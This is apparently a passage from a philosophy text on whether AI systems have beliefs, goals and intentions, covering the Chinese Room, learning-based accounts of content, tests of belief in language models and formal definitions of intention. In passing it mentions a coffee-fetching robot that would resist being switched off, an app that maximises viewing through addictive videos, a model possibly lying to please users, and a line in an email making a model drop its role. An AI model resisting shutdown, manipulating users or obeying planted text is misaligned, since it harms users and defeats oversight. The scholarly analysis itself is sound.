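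Unlike the operator, who chooses every movement, a user who gives instructions to a language model may state a goal once and leave the model to work out how to achieve it.

### Inner states and the Chinese Room

Representationalists can exclude the lookup table and the puppet by looking at what causes their behaviour. The puppet contains no state that stands for a drink and steers it to the fridge. Block's machine contains lists of remarks, which do not combine as beliefs and desires do. On this view, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor did much to develop, a chess program wants to keep its queen only if some state inside it stands for keeping the queen and helps produce moves that keep it. Many programs contain something similar, such as a table that gives a queen nine points and a pawn one. If an engineer changed the nine to zero, the program would start giving its queen away.

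This requirement can seem too strict. Dennett reported a remark that one chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark accurately described the program's play, but no part of the program stated such a rule, and the tendency came from many other rules acting together. A representationalist can reply that this was a regularity in the program's play and not one of its beliefs. If so, people may have fewer beliefs and desires than they suppose, because much of what they do could arise in the same way.

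Representationalists must also explain how an inner state comes to be about anything. The philosopher John Searle distinguished **original intentionality**, which a thought has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which a petrol gauge gets from the people who read it. He argued that running a computer program can never be enough to produce original intentionality.

In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the ones the book specifies and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the man understands none of them. He may pass out the characters for "I would like some rice" without wanting rice or knowing that he has asked for it. Searle argued that a computer running the same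 program has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

According to the **systems reply**, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand Chinese though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he might then contain two sets of beliefs and desires, only one of which he can sincerely report. For example, he might say in English that he would like coffee, while his answers in Chinese still express a desire for rice.

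The systems reply shows that the man's lack of understanding doesn't prove that the system lacks it too. But it doesn't show that the system understands anything, or explain where the symbols would get their content if neither the man nor an outside reader supplies it.

### Content from a history of learning

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan answered that content comes from history. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions for a system's behaviour to count as action:

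- Some type of internal state correlates with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. The bird tries pecking, the pellets taste good, and learning connects the state to pecking. Learning recruits the state because it indicates red pellets, and on Dretske's account the bird now believes that there are red pellets in front of it. The state has this content without anyone outside the bird interpreting it, so its intentionality isn't derived.

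The bird's learning history also explains how it can be wrong. If it pecks at a red bead, it is making a mistake, because it learned to peck as a result of the state occurring with pellets, and beads played no part in that learning. If the state were about whatever triggers it, it would be about beads as well as pellets, and the bird could never be wrong. On Dretske's view, then, two birds could have identical wiring, but the state would have this content only in a bird whose wiring came about through this kind of learning.

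Dennett asked why Dretske requires learning, when evolution or design could set up the same connection. As Butlin explains, one reason is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Another is that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. Millikan's version gives natural selection the role that Dretske gives to learning, so an animal's unlearned states can also have content.

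Either kind of history can leave it unclear what a state represents. Toads have states that fire when something small, dark and moving comes near, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that the states represent small, dark, moving things. Others would say that they represent flies, or food. The history of selection fits all three descriptions, because the small, dark, moving things near the toads were usually flies, and therefore food.

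Davidson's **Swampman**, from 1987, is the usual test case for historical views. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and greets his friends. It has no history of learning or selection, so on these views it has no beliefs, desires or goals. Using the intentional stance, one could predict the copy's behavior as well as Davidson's, and many people find it absurd to say that the copy heads for the house without wanting to get there.

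Davidson held that Swampman could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Defenders can add that it would soon begin to learn, and that intuitions about such an improbable event are weak evidence. A copied language model differs from Swampman because the original's training determined its parameters.

### Reinforcement learning and instrumental value

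Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training gave it patterns of activity that go with images of pandas and cause it to answer "panda", so it meets all three conditions. But AlexNet pursues no goal. Like a heart, it has a function without being an agent.

According to Butlin, AlexNet's training was not sensitive to **instrumental value**, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplied the correct label after each image, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which image came next. By contrast, DQN, which learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, received only the change in score as feedback, and its moves affected what appeared on the screen next. In a game, a move that scores nothing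 may be the only way to reach the part where points are available.

DQN used a method called Q-learning. It adds one term to the model-free rule for the rat's lever:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a simulated mouse can either eat a crumb worth 0.2, which ends the run, or open a door. The door earns nothing but leads to a piece of cheese worth 1. If the values for the door and the cheese start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, three runs through the door change them as follows:

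| run | value of opening the door | value of eating the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

After two runs, the door is worth more than the crumb, although opening it has never brought an immediate reward. The mouse now has a reason to open the door, and that reason depends on what happens afterwards.

On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if it responds selectively to its inputs because of a process that includes learning, is sensitive to how its actions affect the situations it faces next, and works to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes. This excludes a program that only plans with a model its programmers supplied, because it has learned nothing. It also generally excludes a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation in which it makes its next choice.

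Butlin counts DQN as an agent even after engineers stop training it, because what it learned still explains its moves. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally don't count a policy that no longer changes as an agent. In another paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin attributes a stronger form of agency to systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead.

Butlin's account also has a consequence like Swampman's. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves as DQN in the same situations. Butlin denies that this mimic would be an agent, because its own training did not depend on what the moves achieved. He may be right about agency, but as long as neither network learned anything more, someone who had to predict or contain them would have no reason to treat them differently.

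### Representations and goals in language models

Language models do well on many of the conditions that philosophers set for inner representations. Goldstein and Levinstein examine five: the states must carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that training is enough like natural selection to meet the last condition, since it keeps parameters that reduce prediction error.

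Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program, called a probe, used the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different board, and the predicted moves changed as expected. They also left one of the four possible openings out of training, and the model did equally well on games that began with it, which a lookup table of past games could not do. However, later work suggested that the model chooses moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

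A version of Searle's worry remains despite these results, because a model that has only read text has never encountered the things the text describes. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argued that when an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus will have no idea what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause text about cats, which shapes the model. They add that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. The objection also doesn't apply in the same way to models that take in images.

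A system can represent the world without having a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act as well as representations, and they leave open whether language models have such dispositions. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. These agents divide a task into parts, test their work and revise the plan when a test fails. But users supply their goals, each session tends to start afresh, and training may leave the agents with competing tendencies that have no clear order of priority.

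Goldstein and Levinstein find instability potentially the most damaging evidence, since a small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a new agent. The agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, although the same model wrote a poem for someone else an hour ago. Another is that both conversations serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, contradictory statements might be evidence that the model is lying, rather than that it believes nothing.

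Murray Shanahan and colleagues explained the instability in 2023 as **role play**. On their account, a chatbot produces text that suits the character the conversation has set up, and it may leave much about that character undecided. They gave the example of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model need not have chosen an object, and if the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different one that fits the same answers.

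On this account, a character's goals are no more the model's own than Macbeth's ambition is the actor's. But a role-playing model with access to an email account can send real emails and do real harm. A model is also harder to separate from its role than an actor is. If training made one character appear in nearly every conversation and pursue the same goals each time, an interpretationist would see little difference between a model that played the character and one that had the character's goals.

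On Butlin's account, whether a model is an agent depends partly on how it was trained. Learning to predict finished text gives a model no practice at influencing what comes next, so in 2022 he denied that models trained only in this way are agents. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can remove that obstacle. When developers reward a coding model for a finished repair, an early step such as writing a test gets its value from later steps, as opening the door did for the mouse. Such a model could be an agent by Butlin's standard, but we would still need to find out which goal its training had given it.

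*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the outputs could have literal meanings only if the models had certain kinds of intention, which they cannot plausibly have. It rejects the reply that deference can take the place of intentions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) offers another reason to doubt that meaning requires the models to have intentions, arguing that even new text may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote.

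Only the second premise matters for goals, and interpretationists have reason to dispute it if attributing intentions to a model predicts what it does. The premise concerns only the intentions that meaningful speech requires, so even if it is true, a system without them might still have a simpler goal, as a bacterium does.

### Predicting a model's decisions from its beliefs

Interpretationism makes the question partly experimental, because researchers can check how well attributed beliefs predict what a model does. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder reported such a test on nine language models. In one task, a model read a patient's age, medical history and other details and decided whether to screen the patient for chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, where players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and decided whether to vote a player out.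 In the third, it forecast the results of social-science experiments. Each task had 500 cases.

For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these set the stakes in one of three ways. For kidney disease, one matching set was:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
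- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

All three call for the same choice. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains on average

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

points, which is positive only when p is above 0.2.

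They then assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. Their formula for the decisions amounts to

odds of "yes" = (odds of the event at z ÷ odds of the event at the threshold)^k.

The threshold is the degree of belief, z, at which the model outputs yes half the time, and k is how sharply its outputs change around that point. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If z = 1/3, the odds of disease implied by z are 0.5, twice the threshold odds. With k = 2, the odds of a yes are then 2² = 4, or a probability of 80%. If z = 0.1, the probability is about 16%.

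Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. They inferred z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the models' responses. Predictions for less capable models were much worse.

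For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate when the formula had been fitted only to other tasks or other ways of stating the stakes. Using two hidden numbers instead of one barely changed the results, so a single degree of belief seems to be enough. The probability a strong model stated was enough on its own to give more than 90% of the predictive success. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

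These results are better evidence for beliefs than for desires. Most of the decisions came with the stakes specified, so a model that chose well was following a goal it had been given, like a navigation system with an address. Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions. They also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

They also looked at whether a belief belongs to a model or to one conversation with it. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about the same case five times and gave five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two conversations with the same model about the same patient could therefore involve noticeably different beliefs.

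### The model, the character and the model with its tools

Whether a goal is the system's own also depends on what counts as the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on choices of this kind. Building on the account of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues, they say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that establishing any of these properties requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. The four choices together form a **reference frame**.

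Suppose a developer asks a language model to play a cautious engineer and repair a program. The model can run commands and save notes. The agent could be the model alone, the engineer it plays, or the model together with its tools and notes.

**Individuality** requires a boundary, and even the model alone has no obvious one. It gives a probability for each possible next word, and a random number generator then picks one. An observer can put the generator inside or outside the system. Abel and colleagues describe a similar choice about neural networks, and mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or the surroundings.

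A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball lacks **source of action** because the cause of its fall lies outside it. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer must choose which causes to include to settle such cases. They cite Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables can determine whether an agent is identified at all. Suppose a model uses tools to run a test, receives an error message and issues another command. If the system's boundary includes only the model, the message is an outside cause of the next command. If the boundary also includes the tools, the system ran the test, produced the message and responded to it.

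**Normativity** means that the system has a goal. This criterion needs some principle for excluding trivial goals. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system has a goal also depends on where we draw its boundary. When a model plays a cautious engineer, avoiding risky changes is clearly a goal of the character, but it may not be a goal of the model, which can also play a reckless engineer.

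**Adaptivity** depends on which changes count. The model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so the same text always gives the same probabilities. An observer will say that the model adapts if responding differently to different inputs is enough, but not if the rule that turns text into probabilities has to change. The model with its notes adapts by either standard, because a lesson it saves on Monday can change how it responds to the same request on Tuesday.

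Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and each is a matter of fact once someone has chosen what to measure it against. Similarly, people can check whether the model with its notes returns to the repair after an interruption, and the answer doesn't depend on what they want it to be.

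There can also be good reasons to choose one frame over another. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest choosing by predictive power, though they leave open which principles are defensible. An interpretationist might choose the character for a short conversation and the model with its tools for a week-long project. A representationalist would look for the states that cause the behaviour, most of which are in the model. On Butlin's account, it matters which system was trained, and developers may have trained the model to use those tools.

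It also matters why someone is asking. A company deciding whether to give the engineer access to its customer records needs to know what the model will do with its tools. The character's caution is evidence about that, but weak evidence if a line in an email can make the model drop the character.

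## What a system does on purpose and what it merely brings about

Two systems that both pursue goals can cause the same outcome when only one of them intends it. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the best-known example. A man works a hand pump that fills the water tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the well, and the people in the house will die. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household are four descriptions of the man's one action.

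Anscombe's test was to ask "Why?" of each description. A man who is in on the plot can answer every time. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Michael Thompson points out in his entry on Anscombe in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) that these answers reverse the order in which the plotter planned, since he began with the deaths and reasoned back to the pump. A man who knows nothing about the poison can answer the early questions, but when asked why he is poisoning the household, he will say he didn't know he was. He therefore poisons the household unintentionally, even though he fills the tank intentionally.

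Anscombe also considered a man who knows about the poison but had no part in putting it there. He says he doesn't care what is in the water, because he wants his pay and is only doing his usual job. By her criteria, he does not poison the household intentionally. We might still blame him for the deaths, so what someone intends and what they are to blame for are separate questions.

Intending an outcome is different from knowing it will happen. Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopper who carries a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if a list doesn't match what is in the basket, the shopper has to change the basket, while the detective has to change his list. Similarly, if a tank stays empty, a system that merely predicted it would fill should revise its prediction, whereas one that intends to fill it should try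 again.

### Means, side effects and plans

In 1987, Michael Bratman used two imagined bombers to make the difference between a means and a side effect precise. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children, which will frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both want to win the war, are certain that the children will die, and may regret it, but only Terror Bomber intends to kill them.

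Bratman explained this by the role an intention plays in later thought and action. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when the school is full. If a useful troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to reject it because it conflicts with his plan, while Strategic Bomber can accept it. And if the bomb misses the school, Terror Bomber will have to try again, but Strategic Bomber is finished once the factory is destroyed.

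Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) describes people as "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do. Bratman disagreed with philosophers who thought an intention was just a combination of desires and beliefs. Someone in London can want to be in both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow, but she cannot sensibly intend to fly to both. Once she has decided on Los Angeles, she can stop weighing the two cities and start looking for a flight, and she has a reason to turn down a dinner in London.

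Computer scientists built this idea into **belief-desire-intention** systems, programs that keep separate records of what they believe, what they want to achieve and which plans they have adopted. Cohen and Levesque gave the standard logical account in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). In their account, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't give up the goal until it believes that the goal has been met or never can be. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to do the action, believing just beforehand that it is about to do it. The requirement of belief excludes actions done by accident.

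A delivery robot with this kind of commitment would keep trying to deliver a parcel after the customer cancelled the order, because delivery is still possible. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent fanatically committed. To avoid this behavior, Cohen and Levesque also allowed commitments that depend on a reason, so that the robot drops the delivery when it learns that nobody wants the parcel.

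Their account also allows for side effects. A patient may intend to have a tooth filled and believe that it will hurt, without being committed to the pain. If the filling turns out to be painless, she doesn't then try to bring the pain about.

In these programs, an engineer can find out what the system intends by reading its list of adopted plans. A network trained on data has no such list. A researcher could ask a chatbot Anscombe's question, but its answer might be only a plausible explanation, and a program that has learned to play a video game cannot answer at all. Recent definitions of intention for learning systems therefore rely on what the system would do if things were different.

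### The counterfactual test

An agent is acting in order to bring about an outcome if it would have no reason to act as it does were that outcome going to happen anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

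They built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Both definitions need a causal model, which describes how each event depends on others, and a utility function for the agent. The central condition in Ward and colleagues' version is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W].

- π is the policy the agent follows, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed.
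- U is the agent's total utility, and E is the average over everything that the agent thinks might happen.
- Y is a set of results that includes the outcome in question.
- W specifies the chance circumstances, or "settings", in which each result in Y is fixed to whatever π would have produced.

The left side is what the agent expects from acting as it does. The right side is what it could expect from doing something else if the results in Y came about anyway. If the right side is at least as large, those results were the agent's reason for preferring π to π̂. Y and W must also be as small as possible, so that removing any result or setting from them makes the condition fail. Otherwise, a side effect could count as intended just because Y also contained the real aim.

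To apply this to the bombers, suppose that winning the war is worth 100 to each of them, that each counts the children's deaths as a loss of 20, and that flying the mission costs 1. Each can fly or stay at home. Flying is worth

100 − 20 − 1 = 79

to both, and staying at home is normally worth 0. The table shows what staying at home would be worth if one result were certain anyway.

| bomber | result that is certain anyway | flying | staying at home | does he intend the result? |
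|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | the children die | 79 | 80 | yes |
| Terror | the enemy panics | 79 | 100 | yes |
| Strategic | the children die | 79 | −20 | no |
| Strategic | the factory is destroyed | 79 | 100 | yes |

If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would not need to fly, because their deaths would cause the panic that brings him victory, but Strategic Bomber would still have to destroy the factory. The two have the same utilities and expect the same deaths, and the test distinguishes them by whether the deaths lead to victory. It also counts means as intended, as Bratman did. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. If it must resist being switched off in order to fetch the coffee, it intends to resist.

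People often act for several reasons at once, so Y can contain more than one result. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so that giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were sure to get one benefit anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, and she would still give. If she were sure to get two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would not give. She intends all three benefits, because each belongs to a pair that would change her decision if guaranteed, though neither benefit in the pair would change it alone. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend to receive the newsletter, because it belongs to no such pair.

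Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also required that an intended outcome be the best one the agent thinks its action could lead to. They wanted to exclude cases such as one in which a surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer as a last resort and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he didn't intend the patient to die.

This condition causes trouble when the best outcome depends on luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a video app that earns a point whenever its user is watching, and so shows addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the app. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app then intends only the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, which it cannot influence. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the viewing that its choice of videos brings about. They use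 the settings in W to separate these two kinds of viewing.

### How the answer depends on the model

The results for the bombers depend on which events are separate in the causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this when they applied their definition to a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. The lever sends the trolley round a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops. If hitting the man and killing him are two events in the model, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If they are one event, the person intends his death.

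Terror Bomber can use the same excuse. Suppose the model includes the destruction of the school as a separate event that causes both the deaths and the panic. If the deaths were certain but the school stayed standing, nobody would panic, and staying at home would be worth −20 to him. He would then intend to destroy the school but not to kill the children, as with Strategic Bomber. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a model with a single event is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine one thing happening without the other. To apply this to a learning system, we would need to know how the system divides up events, which its developers didn't write down.

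In another example, a student studies for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job that follows from them raises it by another 10, so studying yields 19. If she were guaranteed the job but not the grades, not studying would yield 10, so she would still study. If she were guaranteed the grades, the job would follow and not studying would yield 20, so she wouldn't study. The smallest set of guaranteed results that removes her reason to study is therefore the grades alone, and by the definition she doesn't intend to get the job, though she wants it just as much. Adding a separate event to the model for her satisfaction with the grades fixes this, but it is uncomfortable that her intentions should depend on that modeling choice.

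Which results count as intended also depends on the action used for comparison. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. Compared with a second job that pays the same and would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way. This dependence seems less worrying than the dependence on events, since people also answer "Why did you do that?" differently depending on what they think the alternative was.

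### The right outcome in the wrong way

Davidson's climber, whose hand slipped at the thought of dropping his companion, also tests these definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least one alternative and expected none to be better. They argue that the climber had no alternative by the time his grip failed, so he did not intend to let go.

That is the right answer, but whoever builds the model has to decide beforehand that the slip was not a choice, which is what needed explaining. Engineers can sometimes settle this question for a machine by inspecting it. If a robot that is supposed to empty a glass knocks it over, the records may show whether a command or a faulty motor moved the arm. The question is harder to settle if the fault lies inside the network that makes the decisions.

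Both definitions do better on a related case that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1966. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis thought the pedestrian was almost certainly a stranger, so he would have preferred not to hit him. Ward and colleagues draw the causal model from the agent's point of view, and in Louis's model the uncle and the pedestrian are two people. But if Louis had recognised his uncle at the last moment and swerved into him from shock, the case would pose the same problem as the climber's.

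### Tests on trained systems

Researchers seldom know the causal model or the utility function of a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of their definition that uses behaviour alone. An experimenter makes an outcome certain and sees whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change to the situation would have had the same effect, the system intended the outcome. They prove that this agrees with the original definition under two conditions:

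- The system is **robustly optimal**, meaning that it chooses the best policy however the experimenter changes its environment.
- It changes its policy only when that brings strictly more utility.

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to results that other researchers published in 2022 on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin, although it had collected coins very reliably in training. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course, so by the same test they intended to get the coin.

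In practice, nobody could check every smallest set of results, so strictly the experiment shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the right. It is still a clear example of two agents that did equally well in ordinary play but had different intentions.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023:

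- A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help.
- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but continued if the user had said "apple".
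- When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first, and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

These demonstrations used a few short conversations with a model that is now old, and they don't measure how often it behaved this way. The goal in the banana game also came from the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own.

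Another example exposed a weakness in the method. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. GPT-4 might not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or naming C-4 might have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

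However, the added sentence gave GPT-4 two pieces of information: that the user already had the knowledge, and what the text was about. An experimenter could separate these by running a third version in which the user says the text describes C-4 but does not claim to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused in that version, its refusal would not be evidence about what it had intended before. The heart-attack example needs a similar check, because an ambulance on its way also changes what advice is sensible.

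The test depends mostly on the assumption that the system is robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough because it adapts to many tasks, but they accept that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way. If they don't, the test can err in either direction. The well-practised rat that kept pressing its lever after its food was spoiled might also keep pressing if the food were free. Under the test, it would not count as pressing to get food, which may be correct. But a language model can also change its answer because of an irrelevant change in wording, and the test would then detect an intention where there was none.

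When Ward and colleagues apply the test to GPT-4, they also count a different response to a new input as a change of policy. A critic could say that, by that standard, a thermostat changes its policy when the room warms up and therefore intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They say it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent, which makes the difference between GPT-4 and the thermostat one of degree.

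### What criminal law counts as intended

Courts have had to decide for centuries whether someone did a thing on purpose. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses English and American criminal law to say what an algorithm would need in order to intend a result. It must be able to choose among actions, to predict what they will cause using a causal model of its own, to form plans, and to prefer some states of the world to others. It **directly intends** a result if four conditions hold:

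- It could have acted differently.
- It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
- It foresees that its action could cause the result.
- It aims at the result.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. An agent can also intend a result that he fails to bring about, or never could have. Someone who plants a dud that undercover police sold him as a working bomb intends an explosion, because intention depends on what he believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, going by ordinary usage, find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, and would say that he hopes to.

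Like Bratman, the law treats the means to an end as intended. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further aim.

The law differs most from the counterfactual definitions over side effects. Suppose a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, and knows that the explosion will kill everyone on board. When Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case, it followed that the man did not intend the deaths. English law can still convict him of murder, because it recognises **oblique intent**, which covers side effects that the person knew were virtually certain. In Ashton's formal version, an agent that directly intends one result obliquely intends a side effect if either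 of these holds:

P(side effect | action) > C

P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

C is a threshold, such as 0.95. The second condition deals with unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the chance of deaths is only 0.015, far below the threshold. But if the man gets the explosion he wants, the chance of deaths is 1, so he obliquely intends them. Leaving aside the special laws of war, Strategic Bomber obliquely intends the children's deaths for the same reason.

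Ashton considers this kind of intent especially important for algorithms, because he thinks they are more likely to cause harm as a side effect of a narrow objective than to aim at harm. This intent should also be easier to establish, since a court needs to know only that the algorithm had some other aim, not what that aim was.

Ashton's definition of direct intent has a flaw. It lets a court infer that an agent aimed at a result if the agent could foresee that another option was less likely to cause it. Strategic Bomber could have stayed at home, which would have been less likely to kill the children, and he also meets the other three conditions. By this definition he directly intends the deaths, so the definition fails to distinguish direct from oblique intent. Ashton defends the rule by saying that courts do infer aims in this way. That inference is reasonable when someone points a loaded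 gun at another person's head and fires, but not when the result is a side effect.

Investigators may have better evidence of an algorithm's intent than its actions alone. A judge in one English murder trial told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he intended. Ashton points out that people can look inside an algorithm, though one that has learned without a model of its environment may contain no explicit predictions. If the algorithm's policy is fixed, that policy also determines in advance what it will do in every situation it may meet.

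An algorithm that chooses at random is a harder case. The Random Darknet Shopper was a Swiss program that bought random items from illegal online markets for an art exhibition. It bought ecstasy tablets, and the local prosecutor considered pressing charges but dropped the matter once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the tablets. The program could have bought something else, but its method of choosing did not favor ecstasy over anything else on offer. Ashton similarly doubts that a learning system intends the results of the random actions it takes to explore.

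### Five measures of behaviour

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, also use a random agent to make a point, but they take a different approach from Ashton and from the counterfactual definitions. They avoid assumptions about an agent's beliefs, desires or goals and look for a statistical pattern in its actions and surroundings. From neuroscientists' accounts of intention they take five features, each with a measure from information theory:

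- **Conflict:** how uncertain the agent's next action remains for an observer who knows its surroundings. It should be high.
- **Control:** how far the agent acts against cues that made its action less likely than usual. A commuter who sees a $20 bill on the pavement and walks on to work shows control.
- **Memory:** how much its past actions reveal about its next one. It should be high.
- **Endogeny:** how little any single event adds to a prediction of its next action, once the observer knows its last one. The amount should be close to zero.
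- **Complexity:** how much events reveal about the next action when taken together but not separately. It should be high.

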